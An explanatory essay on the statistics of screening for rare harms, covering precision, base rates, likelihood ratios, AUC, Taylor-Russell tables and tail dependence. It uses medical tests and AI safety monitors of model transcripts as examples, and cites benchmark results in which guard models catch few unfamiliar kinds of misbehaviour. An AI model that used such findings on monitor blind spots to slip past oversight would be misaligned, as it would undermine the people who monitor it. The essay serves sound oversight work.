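# Screening for rare, high-risk cases with weakly correlated measures

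## What screening with a cut-off does, and how its errors are counted

Screening sorts a large population with a quick, imperfect test so that a slower, more expensive examination can go to the few members who most need it. Health services screen newborn babies for hearing loss and women for breast cancer, and developers of AI systems can screen their models' conversations for signs of dangerous behaviour. *Screening programmes* (2020), a short guide from the World Health Organization's European office, compares the process to a sieve. It also quotes the 1968 report by Wilson and Jungner, from which it dates modern screening, as saying that a screening test "is not intended to be diagnostic". People who test positive go on to a physician, who finds out whether they have the disease.

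Screening is hardest when the harm is rare and the test is only weakly correlated with it. Such a test can pick out a small group whose risk is many times the average and still be wrong about nearly everyone in it. Explaining why requires a few terms, which often have different names in medicine and machine learning.

### Score, cut-off and flag

The test gives each case a *score*, a number that stands in for (is a proxy for) something harder to observe. The *outcome* is whether the case is harmful. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of PSA density, a score calculated by dividing the blood level of a protein from the prostate by the volume of the gland. The outcome is whether the patient has clinically significant prostate cancer, which a biopsy determines. The score is useful because biopsies are invasive and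 expensive.

The screener then picks a *cut-off*. Cases that score above it get a *flag* and the rest pass. As WHO points out, the scores of healthy and affected people always overlap, so no cut-off fully separates the two groups, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Monaghan and colleagues show this with data from 2,162 men who had biopsies. With the cut-off at 0.08, the test catches 98% of the cancers but also flags 84% of the men without cancer. Raising the cut-off to 0.15 lowers the second figure to 43%, but the test then finds only 72% of the cancers. At 0.05, it misses almost no cancers but flags 97% of the men without cancer.

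An AI *monitor* works in the same way. It is a classifier or language model that scores what an AI system says or does for signs of harm. Its cases are *transcripts*, each the record of one interaction or task run. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, a common type of monitor that estimates the probability that a conversation is unsafe. They used only ordinary safe conversations to set the cut-off t, choosing it so that P(S(x) > t) = 0.01, where S(x) is the score of conversation x. This flags 1% of those conversations. They then measured the share of unsafe conversations that scored above t.

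The running example is a monitor that reads 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 40% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but real monitors come near them. One guard model that Feng and colleagues trained caught 38.8% of unsafe conversations, averaged over eight test sets, when set to flag 1% of harmless ones. It caught 90.8% on the one set with a familiar kind of harm, but averaged about 31% on the other seven, which held kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, reports that the service caught 88.6% of harmful English cases while flagging 1.3% of harmless ones.

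### The two-by-two table

Every transcript is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or does not, so there are four counts. All the measures below are ratios of these counts or their totals, except the AUC, which is calculated from the scores.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 40 (true positives) | 9,999 (false positives) | 10,039 |
| **Not flagged** | 60 (false negatives) | 989,901 (true negatives) | 989,961 |
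| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

For this table, we assume we know which 100 transcripts are harmful, much as Monaghan and colleagues assume for simplicity that a biopsy is always right. In practice, the 60 misses are the hardest to count, because they are among nearly a million transcripts that nobody had a reason to open.

The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true-positive rate. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 99% here.

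Sensitivity and the false-positive rate each use only one column of the table. Someone reviewing a flagged transcript needs a ratio from the top row, *precision*, which is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. Medicine calls this positive predictive value. Here it is 40 of 10,039, or about 0.4%. The monitor flags only 1% of harmless transcripts, yet 99.6% of its flags are false, because harmless transcripts are so common that 1% of them far outnumber the harmful ones it catches. Mistaking the false-positive rate for the share of flags that are false is the base-rate fallacy.

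Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor classifies correctly, is not a useful measure here. It is 98.99% in the example, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.

*Lift* is precision divided by the base rate, or how many times riskier a flagged case is than an average one. In the example, it is 0.398% divided by 0.01%, or about 40. The monitor's flags add far more information than those from PSA density at the 0.08 cut-off, although their precision is much lower (0.4% against 26%). In the PSA density sample, 23% of all the men had the cancer, so a flag raised a man's risk by a factor of only 1.1. The monitor's precision is lower because its target is more than two thousand times rarer.

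### Bayes' rule in odds form

The *likelihood ratio* is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For the monitor it is 40% over 1%, which is 40: a harmful transcript is forty times as likely to draw a flag as a harmless one. It enters Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, which takes its simplest form in odds. Odds compare the harmful cases with the harmless ones, where a probability compares them with the total. The rule is then:

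odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The table shows why. Before screening, there are 100 harmful transcripts and 999,900 harmless ones, so the odds that a transcript is harmful are 1 to 9,999. The monitor keeps 40% of the harmful transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones, which multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.01, or 40. The new odds are 40 to 9,999, matching the top row of the table. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability of 40/10,039, again about 0.4%.

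Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) apply the same steps to an eye scan in *Likelihood ratios*. About 2.5% of people over 40 in southern India have the most common form of glaucoma. The scan has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 3%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. They calculate a 37.5% chance of glaucoma after a positive scan (34% without their rounding of the odds) and judge this too low for a diagnosis. Their guide to interpretation describes a likelihood ratio above 10 as a large and often conclusive increase in the likelihood of disease. The monitor's ratio is 40, yet its flags are not conclusive. This kind of rule of thumb depends on an unstated assumption about the base rate, that the doctor already has some reason to suspect the disease.

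The rule holds for odds, not probabilities, and even teaching texts sometimes confuse the two. Kallner (2017), in *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, states that the probability after a test is the probability before it times the likelihood ratio, though his worked example correctly uses odds. Multiplying the probability directly makes almost no difference when the harm is very rare. For example, 0.01% times 40 is 0.400%, and the true value is 0.398%. For the eye scan, it would give 50% instead of 34%.

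This is also why lift and the likelihood ratio are nearly equal in the running example but differ elsewhere. Suppose the same monitor, with the same two error rates, screened a population in which 23% of cases were harmful. Its likelihood ratio would still be 40. Its precision would rise to 92%, but its lift would fall to 4, because precision cannot exceed 100%, which is only about 4.3 times the base rate of 23%.

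The same rule applies to unflagged cases, but the multiplier is the share of harmful cases that pass divided by the share of harmless cases that pass. For the monitor, that is 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61, so an unflagged transcript has a risk of roughly one in 16,500, compared with an average of one in 10,000. The absence of a flag is weak reassurance because the monitor's sensitivity is only 40%.

The discussion so far treats the two error rates as fixed properties of the test. Monaghan and colleagues recommend this for practical purposes, but note that study design and population can shift the rates. Parikh and colleagues are warier, because a test finds advanced disease more easily than early disease, so its sensitivity depends on which patients are tested. Tests of monitors support the warier view. *SITO* found a sensitivity of 93.6% on overt cases and 88.2% on subtle ones. Sensitivity also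 varied with the language model that had generated the test cases, from 93.6% for Claude's to 67.9% for Qwen's, although the latter figure rests on only 28 harmful cases. Feng and colleagues found a much wider gap, with the guard model catching 90.8% of familiar harm but none of the conversations in which an assistant supplied insecure code. A monitor's sensitivity of 40% therefore applies to a particular mixture of harms and may not hold when the mixture changes.

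### The AUC and the correlation

Each cut-off yields a sensitivity and a false-positive rate. Plotting these pairs for every possible cut-off, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The running example is one point on such a curve, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 40%. The area under the curve, or *AUC*, summarizes the curve in one number. Hanley and McNeil showed in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) that this area equals the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. The AUC is 0.5 for a score that ranks at random and 1 for a perfect score.

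The table does not determine the monitor's AUC, because it records only which side of the cut-off each transcript fell on, not its score. Very different monitors could produce the same 10,039 flags. If the monitor produced only flags, and ties were broken by a coin toss, a random harmful transcript would outrank a random harmless one 69.5% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.695. If the scores of the two groups instead follow bell curves of equal width, the same table implies an AUC of about 0.93.

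Conversely, Kallner notes that any number of differently shaped ROC curves can have the same AUC. This matters a good deal when harm is rare. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* also describes the AUC as the average sensitivity over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Nearly all of that range is useless to somebody with a million transcripts. At a false-positive rate of 50%, the monitor would flag half a million of them. Yet rates from 50% upwards carry half the weight in the average, while rates below 1%, where anyone would run the monitor, carry one hundredth.

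*Correlation* is an older and more general summary. It is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, with 0 for no such tendency and 1 for a perfect rising line. It also works for yes-or-no quantities, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. In the running example, the correlation between flag and harm is about 0.04, which most people would read as negligible.

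### A success and a failure at once

That reading is hard to reconcile with the top row of the table, where the flagged 1% of transcripts contains 40% of the harmful cases. A reviewer who opens the 10,039 flagged transcripts finds 40 harmful cases, compared with an expected one in the same number of transcripts chosen at random. But 9,999 of the flags, more than 99%, are false, so a policy that punished or blocked on a flag alone would act wrongly about 250 times for each time it acted correctly.

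Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, considers a test for mild cognitive impairment with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, in a population of 10,000 people with a base rate of 1%. The test gives 80 true positives and 495 false ones, so 86% of the positive results are wrong, and he calls it "clearly useless". It is useless for diagnosis, but as a screen it narrows the search from 10,000 people to 575 and keeps four fifths of the cases, a lift of about 14. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what follows a positive result, and Colquhoun notes that no useful treatment exists for the people the test would find.

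Both descriptions of the monitor are correct. The false flags come from the large number of harmless transcripts. The concentration of harm comes, less obviously, from how the scores of harmful and harmless cases thin out towards the top of the scale.

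## How a weak correlation concentrates risk among the highest scores

We can place every case on a single scale by its amount of harm. One transcript may show slight carelessness, another a small deception and a third an attempt at sabotage. A case counts as harmful when it passes a chosen threshold on that scale. The *latent correlation*, r, is the correlation between the score and the amount of harm, before we divide cases into harmful and not harmful.

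### The model behind the Taylor-Russell tables

Personnel psychologists met the same problem when they used tests to choose employees. In 1939, Taylor and Russell, in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, objected to how their colleagues judged these tests. Test scores usually had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.50 with later job performance, which a customary measure of "efficiency", 1 − √(1 − r²), converted to a discouraging 2% to 13%. That measure describes how much a score reduces the error in predicting each person's performance. An employer who hires only the top scorers needs more of the people hired to be satisfactory, which is easier to achieve.

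Their tables give the share of hired employees who will be satisfactory, based on the correlation, the share of applicants hired and the share of the present workforce that is satisfactory. Suppose half the workforce is satisfactory and the correlation is 0.50. If the employer hires the top 30% of applicants, 74% of them will be satisfactory. If it hires only the top 10%, 84% will be. The test's "efficiency" is 13% in both cases.

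The same table applies to screening for harm if flagged cases replace the people hired and harmful cases replace satisfactory employees. The figure in the table is then the precision.

The tables rest on the *bivariate normal model*. The score X and the harm Y each follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average, and a scatter plot of the two forms an elliptical cloud that is densest in the middle. Among cases with a particular score x, harm then follows its own bell curve, with an average of r·x and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). If b is the line above which harm counts, a case with score x has a probability Φ((r·x − b)/√(1 − r²)) of being harmful, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Averaging this over all the cases above the cut-off a gives the precision:

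P(Y > b | X > a) = (1 / P(X > a)) × ∫ₐ^∞ φ(x) · Φ((r·x − b)/√(1 − r²)) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software that computes the tables, gives an equivalent formula with a double integral. The single integral appears in *Sandwich-adjusted Bayesian copula inference and model checks for joint laboratory extremes* (2026), which applies it to pairs of extreme laboratory results in emergency care.

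### From the top 5% to the top 0.1%

The smallest flagged share in Taylor and Russell's printed tables is 5%. When 5% of cases are harmful and the screener flags the highest-scoring 5%, the tables give precisions of 7%, 11%, 14% and 24% at correlations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. For smaller shares, the formula gives the following results.

| Latent correlation | Precision, top 1% of scores and of harm | Lift | Precision, top 0.1% of scores and of harm | Lift |
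|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.9 | 0.28% | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 3.4 | 0.69% | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 5.6 | 1.5% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 13 | 5.4% | 54 |

If a monitor's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with harmfulness across a million transcripts, the 10,000 transcripts it flags as the top 1% include about 339 of the 10,000 most harmful. A random sample of the same size would include about 100. If both groups are narrowed to the top 0.1%, the monitor's 1,000 flags include about 7 of the 1,000 most harmful transcripts, compared with about one in a random sample. The lift over random sampling doubles from about 3.4 to 7, but the share of flags that are correct falls from about 3.4% to 0.7%.

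A weak correlation can concentrate risk among the highest scores because the tail of a bell curve falls steeply, so a small rise in average harm puts many more cases past a high cutoff. The top 1% of scores average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. At a correlation of 0.2, these flagged cases average 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53 standard deviations above the mean in harm, so most of them are ordinary. But the cutoff for the top 1% of harm is 2.33 standard deviations above the average of all cases and only 1.83 above the average of the flagged ones, after allowing for their slightly narrower spread. A bell curve has 1% of its area beyond 2.33 and 3.4% beyond 1.83, so flagged cases are 3.4 times as likely as the average case to be in the top 1% of harm. For the top 0.1% of both scores and harm, the flagged group's average harm rises only to 0.67 and the cutoff moves out to 3.09, but the curve falls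 so much more steeply there that the risk is nearly seven times the average.

The two slices can differ in size. The monitor in the running example flags about 1% of transcripts to find the 0.01% that are harmful. With a latent correlation of 0.2, it would catch about 6 of the 100 harmful transcripts. It catches 40, which requires a latent correlation of about 0.53, although the correlation between being flagged and being harmful, each recorded as yes or no, is only 0.04.

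### How precision and lift change as the slices shrink

The table follows a general rule. If each slice has size q, the share of all cases that lie in both slices shrinks roughly as q to the power 2/(1 + r), up to a factor that changes slowly with q. If each slice begins at point h on the bell curve, then q shrinks roughly as exp(−h²/2) as h grows. The density of the joint distribution at the corner where both slices begin shrinks as exp(−h²/(1 + r)), which is the first expression raised to the power 2/(1 + r). Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) report the same exponent for the normal model in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (a copula is a joint distribution expressed in ranks).

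Dividing that share by q, the share of cases flagged, gives the precision. Dividing by q again gives the lift:

precision ≈ q^((1 − r)/(1 + r))

lift ≈ q^(−2r/(1 + r))

These describe rates of change and, because of the slow factor, can't be used alone to calculate the precision. At a correlation of 0.2, the exponents are 2/3 for precision and −1/3 for lift, so making both slices ten times smaller should divide precision by about 4.6 and multiply lift by about 2.2. The exact figures in the table are 4.9 and 2.0. For any positive correlation below 1, precision falls towards zero and lift grows without limit as the slices shrink.

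Furman and colleagues also prove that if the sizes of the two slices have a fixed product, the overlap between them, and therefore the lift, is largest when the slices are equal. Flagging 1% of cases to find the most harmful 0.01% gives a lift of 5.9 at a correlation of 0.2, compared with 6.9 when both slices are 0.1%.

If the line for harm stays fixed and only the cut-off on the score rises, precision rises too. *Common Selection Scenarios*, an online guide to selection problems, concludes that for medicine "any r can be useful, if the threshold is sufficiently high". This is true in the normal model, since the average harm at a score of x is r·x, which eventually passes any fixed line, but it helps little when the correlation is weak. With harm defined as the top 1% and a correlation of 0.2, flagging only the top 0.1% of scores instead of the top 1% raises precision from 3.4% to 4.6%, and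 flagging only the top 0.01% raises it to 5.9%. A case would need a score 11.6 standard deviations above the mean to have an even chance of being harmful, and no realistic population contains one. The guide's example, choosing elite military dogs to clone, assumes a correlation of 0.7, at which a score 3.3 standard deviations above the mean would be enough for an even chance of passing the same line.

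### Tail dependence

*Tail dependence* measures how often two quantities are extreme together. Malevergne and Sornette, in *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, define it for financial returns as a limit, the probability that one quantity is in its top slice given that the other is, as both slices shrink to nothing. In screening terms, it is the precision for equal slices in that limit:

λ = limit, as q → 0, of P(harm in its top q | score in its top q)

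In the normal model, the tail dependence λ is zero for every correlation below 1, as the power rule implies. If the model holds, even a strong measure will produce mostly false flags once the target is rare enough. Malevergne and Sornette point out that zero tail dependence does not make the two quantities independent at the extremes. If they were independent, the lift would stay at 1, but in the normal model it keeps growing.

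Because a correlation summarizes the whole range of scores, other joint distributions with the same correlation can produce very different outcomes among the highest scorers, the only group a screener acts on. Allred's *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* compares two invented sets of 1,000 test results, both with a correlation of 0.65. In one, low scorers perform at every level but high scorers all perform well, and everyone in the top four of ten score bands succeeds. In the other, low scorers perform predictably but high scorers vary, and success rates at the top are much lower.

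The correlation may also vary between groups of cases. Suppose a monitor's score has a correlation of 0.5 with harm in 40% of transcripts, perhaps those on familiar subjects, and no correlation in the other 60%. The overall correlation is 0.2, but precision is higher than if the correlation were 0.2 in every transcript. It is 5.8% instead of 3.4% for the top 1%, and 2.2% instead of 0.7% for the top 0.1%, because nearly all the correct flags come from the group where the score is informative. *Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas* (2009) finds more generally that when the correlation varies, extremes coincide more often than the overall correlation would suggest.

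A stronger effect comes from *fat tails*, which make extreme values much more common than under a bell curve. The standard example is Student's t distribution, whose tails are fatter when it has fewer "degrees of freedom". Dividing both members of a normal pair by the same random number produces a fat-tailed pair, because both members become extreme together when that number is small. With four degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.2, the precision for the top 1% is about 15%, which is higher than the normal model gives at a correlation of 0.5. As the top slice shrinks toward zero, the precision approaches 13%, compared with zero under the normal model. Even with a correlation of zero, the limit is 7.6%. Malevergne and Sornette conclude that no general relation exists between tail dependence and the correlation coefficient.

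Fat tails can also make a score worthless at the top. Malevergne and Sornette consider a model that suits screening well, in which one quantity (here the score) is a multiple of another (harm) plus independent noise. If harm and noise both follow Student's t with four degrees of freedom, a correlation of 0.2 gives a tail dependence of 0.17%, against 13% for the pair that shared a divisor. The outcome depends on which of the two has the fatter tails:

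- If harm has fatter tails than the noise, tail dependence is 1. The highest scores come almost entirely from extreme harm.
- If the noise has fatter tails than harm, tail dependence is zero. The highest scores come almost entirely from noise, so if the line for harm stays fixed while the cut-off keeps rising, the lift falls back towards 1.

A monitor might have this kind of noise if it gives very high scores to a few harmless conversations about crime fiction. Raising the cut-off would then exclude the harmful cases while still flagging those conversations.

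A correlation of 0.2 is compatible with almost any precision among the highest scores, and data from the extremes are too scarce to show easily which precision applies. Malevergne and Sornette call estimating tail dependence "a strenuous task" because fewer observations remain as the threshold rises. Fitting a family of distributions avoids this shortage, but the choice of family largely determines in advance whether the model has tail dependence. The software guide to the Taylor-Russell tables therefore treats normality as an assumption to check. The figures in the table above are a reasonable first guess when nothing is known about the tails, but a sample of real flags, if a screener can examine one, is more reliable than the model.

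### Why the highest scorer is seldom the most harmful case

Even when high scores mean high risk, the highest score usually doesn't belong to the worst case. Lewis (2014) explains why in *Why the tails come apart*. The fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the very best, and the tallest basketball players are not the best either. Hidden drawbacks of extreme height or speed might account for some of these cases, but the pattern also appears without such drawbacks.

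Lewis imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two are independent. People four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence will be about average in conscientiousness, and there are so few of them that probably none is also exceptionally conscientious. About forty times as many people are at least three standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. Some of these will also be two standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness, which makes them richer than someone four above in intelligence and average in conscientiousness. The very richest therefore tend to come from the larger group just below the top in intelligence.

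The effect is much stronger when the correlation is weak. Among a million transcripts, the highest score will be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. At a correlation of 0.2, the expected harm of that transcript is only about one standard deviation above the mean. The reverse also holds. The single most harmful transcript has an expected score of about one standard deviation above the mean, and only about an 8% chance of being in the flagged top 1%. (Lewis's essay gives a similar illustration, in which a case at +4 on one measure is expected to be at +2 on the other. It attributes this to an R-squared of 0.5, but the figure belongs to a correlation of 0.5. An R-squared of 0.5 would give about +2.8.)

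Ranking cases within the flagged group also adds little information. A formula in Malevergne and Sornette gives the correlation between two jointly normal variables when one is restricted to its highest values. If score and harm have an overall correlation of 0.2, their correlation within the top 1% of scores is only 0.06. A reviewer who reads the flagged cases from the highest score down will do barely better than one who reads them in random order.

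*Why the tails come apart* says that the top-rated option remains the best bet, because nobody knows which of the lower-rated ones is better, so none of this is an argument against flagging high scores. In the normal model, the chance that the top scorer is the true maximum falls to zero as the number of cases n grows, roughly as n^(−(1 − r)/(1 + r)), the same rule that governs precision. This is slower than 1/n, so the top scorer's advantage over a random pick keeps increasing. *Common Selection Scenarios* therefore overstates the problem when it says that the chance approaches 1/n, the same as random guessing.

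The argument also depends on how fat the tails are. *Some Remarks on T-copulas* (2010) considers the correlation between a variable and the same variable with independent noise added, among cases where the original variable is very high. As the cutoff rises, this correlation falls to 0 if the variable and the noise are both normal, but rises to 1 if both have power-law tails (a kind of fat tail). Where a few cases are far more harmful than the rest, the worst of them may well stand out in the scores too.

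### Why most harmful cases are outside the flagged group

Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, raised a different objection in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). Many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few at high risk. The chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, for example, rises steeply with the mother's age, but younger mothers have so many more babies that they have most of the affected ones.

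In the Taylor-Russell model, flagging the top 1% of scores at a correlation of 0.2 finds only 3.4% of the most harmful 1% of cases. Precision is also 3.4%, because the flagged and harmful groups are the same size. To find half of the most harmful 1%, the screener would have to flag about 30% of all cases, at a lift of only 1.7. In Taylor and Russell's tables, the correlation must reach 0.80 before the top 5% of scores includes half of the most harmful 5% of cases.

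Rose distinguished a *high-risk strategy* for prevention, which finds and treats the people most likely to fall ill, from a *population strategy*, which tries to lower everyone's risk a little. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.2, flagging the top 1% and making every flagged case harmless would prevent 3.4% of the harmful cases. Lowering the harm of every case by a fifth of a standard deviation would prevent about 42% of them. Lowering it by little more than a hundredth of a standard deviation would be enough to prevent 3.4%.

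A preventive measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person who takes part, because nearly all the people whose risk it lowers would have stayed well without it. Rose called this difficulty with the population strategy the *prevention paradox*.

Rose's point is a reason not to expect a high-risk strategy to remove most of a harm, and not to assume that the unflagged cases are safe as a group. The flagged cases are still the best ones to review in this model if a screener can review only 1% of cases, because each is 3.4 times as likely to be harmful as an average case. The population strategy needs some means of lowering everyone's risk, and it can burden people who were never in danger. Whether Rose's point applies depends on the joint distribution of score and harm. If harm has much fatter tails than the noise in the score, a small flagged group can contain nearly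 all of the most harmful cases.

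## Why a small correlation with a rare yes-or-no outcome can hide a good detector

The latent correlation treats harm as a matter of degree, but most data record it only as yes or no. A patient either died by suicide or did not, and a reviewer marks a transcript as harmful or harmless. The correlation between a score and a yes-or-no outcome depends on both how well the score detects the harm and how rare the harm is. When harm is rare, even an excellent detector can have a correlation close to zero.

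### Two overlapping curves

Suppose the scores of harmless cases follow a bell curve, and the scores of harmful cases follow another of the same width whose average is d standard deviations higher. This distance is the *separation*, which psychologists call the standardized mean difference or Cohen's d. By Jacob Cohen's conventions, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

If harmless scores average zero, a cut-off at t gives these two rates:

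false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

sensitivity = 1 − Φ(t − d)

The AUC also follows from d. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, so the chance that it is positive is:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

In the running example, a false-positive rate of 1% puts the cut-off 2.33 standard deviations above the average score of harmless transcripts. Since 40% of harmful transcripts score above the cut-off, their average must be 0.25 standard deviations below it, which makes d about 2.07.

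Neither d nor the AUC depends on the base rate, p, but the correlation does. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks as harm becomes rarer. Its covariance with the score is p(1 − p)d, and the variance of all the scores together is 1 + p(1 − p)d². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

When harm is rare, its correlation with the detector's score is roughly d√p, where p is the proportion of cases that are harmful and d is the difference between the average scores of harmful and harmless cases, measured in within-group standard deviations. If harm becomes a hundred times rarer and d stays the same, the correlation falls by a factor of ten, even though the detector distinguishes the two groups just as well.

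| Separation d | AUC | r when half of cases are harmful | r when 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.094 |

When 1 in 1,000 cases is harmful, a detector whose scores have a correlation of 0.063 with harm can rank a random harmful case above a random harmless one 92% of the time (an AUC of 0.92), even though that correlation accounts for only 0.4% of the variance. If half the cases were harmful, the same correlation would mean that the two groups' average scores were 0.13 standard deviations apart and the AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance.

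Turning a score into a flag can raise its correlation with the outcome. In the running example, the flag has a correlation of 0.04 with harm, but the score has only 0.02 if the two-curve model holds. The flag discards the variation in scores among harmless transcripts well below the cut-off, which is most of the variation and has almost no bearing on harm.

### How r and d disagree

*When Effect Sizes Disagree* (McGrath and Meyer, 2006) uses this formula to show that psychologists can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Neuropsychological tests separate people with dementia from healthy people by an average of 1.87 standard deviations. This difference corresponds to a correlation of 0.68 if half the people tested have dementia, 0.49 if 10% do, and 0.30 if 3% do, as in the general population over 65.

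McGrath and Meyer's most extreme case is a questionnaire that measures hopelessness in psychiatric patients, about 1.3% of whom later died by suicide. Its correlation with suicide was 0.077, below Cohen's threshold for a small effect, but the separation between the two groups was 0.73, close to his threshold for a large one. McGrath and Meyer suggest adjusting the correlation benchmarks for the base rate. At 1.3%, a medium correlation would be 0.057 and a large one 0.090, which puts 0.077 between medium and large. They add that most people with high scores do not die by suicide. In the two-curve model, a cut-off with a 5% false-positive rate would catch about 18% of the suicides, and about 95% of the patients flagged would be false positives.

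Pooling data can also raise the correlation without making cases easier to detect. McGrath and Meyer describe an experiment in which two groups of students faked mental illness on a personality questionnaire. One group imitated defendants pleading insanity, and the other imitated people seeking admission to a hospital. The researchers compared both groups with the same 432 psychiatric patients. Averaged over eight indicators of faking, the separations were 1.98 and 2.39 for the two groups and 2.20 when the students were pooled. The correlations were 0.39 and 0.49 for the two groups but 0.54 when pooled, higher than either. The pooled correlation was higher because fakers made up 11% of the combined sample, compared with 5% or 6% when each group was analyzed separately.

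A monitor's correlation with harm can also be much lower in use than in testing, even if it separates harmful from harmless transcripts equally well in both. If the two groups' mean scores are 2 standard deviations apart, the correlation is 0.71 on a test set in which half the transcripts are harmful, but only 0.06 in use if 1 in 1,000 real transcripts is harmful.

McGrath and Meyer think r is a more realistic guide than d to how well a measure predicts an outcome in a particular setting, because r falls as false positives come to outnumber true ones. In a textbook example they quote, smoking has a correlation of only about 0.10 with lung cancer, although it multiplies the risk by about 11. The correlation is low because most smokers never get lung cancer. But they warn against using r to judge the importance of a risk factor. Once more than half of a population is overweight, for example,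 a further rise lowers the correlation between being overweight and its medical complications, even though the health problem grows.

The argument for using r in screening is weak. Precision depends on the base rate, but a screener can calculate precision from d, the base rate and the cut-off. Someone given only r can't tell whether a measure is a good detector of a rare harm or a poor detector of a common one.

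### Two meanings of "weakly correlated"

The Taylor-Russell model allows a direct comparison between the latent correlation and the correlation with a yes-or-no outcome. If harm counts as "yes" above a line b, then:

correlation with yes or no = latent correlation × φ(b)/√(p(1 − p))

The multiplier is 0.80 when half of all cases are harmful, 0.27 when 1% are, and 0.107 when 1 in 1,000 is. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, even a score that tracked the amount of harm perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.107 with the yes-or-no outcome.

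A correlation of 0.2 can therefore describe very different detectors. If it is the latent correlation, and the most harmful 1 in 1,000 cases count as harmful, the harmful cases score about 0.67 standard deviations above the rest on average. The AUC is about 0.68, and the correlation with the yes-or-no outcome is 0.02. (The two-curve model with this separation gives a precision of 0.8% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, close to the 0.7% that the Taylor-Russell model gives for the top 0.1% of scores.)

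If 0.2 is instead the correlation with the yes-or-no outcome, the separation in the two-curve model must be about 6.5, which is nearly perfect. A suitable cut-off would catch about 96% of harmful cases and flag only one harmless case in a million. Readers can therefore tell little about the quality of a measure described as "weakly correlated" with a rare harm unless they know which correlation is meant and how rare the harm is.

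### What a higher cut-off gains and loses

In the two-curve model, the likelihood ratio at an exact score x is the height of the harmful curve divided by the height of the harmless one, or exp(d·x − d²/2). Each extra standard deviation of score therefore multiplies the odds of harm by e^d. This factor is about 1.5 when d = 0.4 and about 20 when d = 3, so raising the cut-off helps a strong detector far more than a weak one.

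The next table assumes a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and compares cut-offs that flag 1% and 0.1% of harmless cases.

| Separation d | Sensitivity at 1% | Precision at 1% | Sensitivity at 0.1% | Likelihood ratio at 0.1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.36% | 3.6 | 0.36% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 0.92% | 1.8% | 18 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 37% | 3.6% | 14% | 138 | 12% |
| 3 | 75% | 7.0% | 46% | 464 | 32% |

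In a million cases, of which 1,000 are harmful, the lower cut-off catches 372 harmful cases and produces 9,990 false flags when d = 2. Raising the cut-off reduces the catches to 138 and the false flags to 999. Precision more than triples because the false flags fall by 90% and the catches by only 63%. When d = 0.4, the same change reduces the catches from 27 to about 4. That is almost as steep a fall as in the false flags, so precision hardly improves.

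If the cut-off is raised until the false-positive rate is 0.01%, a detector with d = 2 reaches a precision of 30% but catches only 4% of harmful cases. With this detector, a case needs a score of about 4.5 to have an even chance of being harmful, and fewer than 1% of harmful cases score that high. With d = 3, the required score is 3.8, which about a fifth of harmful cases exceed. With d = 0.4, it is 17.5, which in practice no case will reach.

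These figures depend on the two curves having the same width, which may not be true of real scores. *Modelling a two-stage adult population screen for autosomal dominant familial hypercholesterolaemia* tests "bad" (LDL) cholesterol as a sign of an inherited disorder that raises it. A cut-off of 5 mmol/L flags 35% of people with the disorder and 7% of everyone else, which implies a separation of 1.09. A cut-off of 4 mmol/L flags 65% and 35%, which implies a separation of 0.77. Two bell curves can match both results if the curve for people with the disorder is about 1.4 times as wide as the other.

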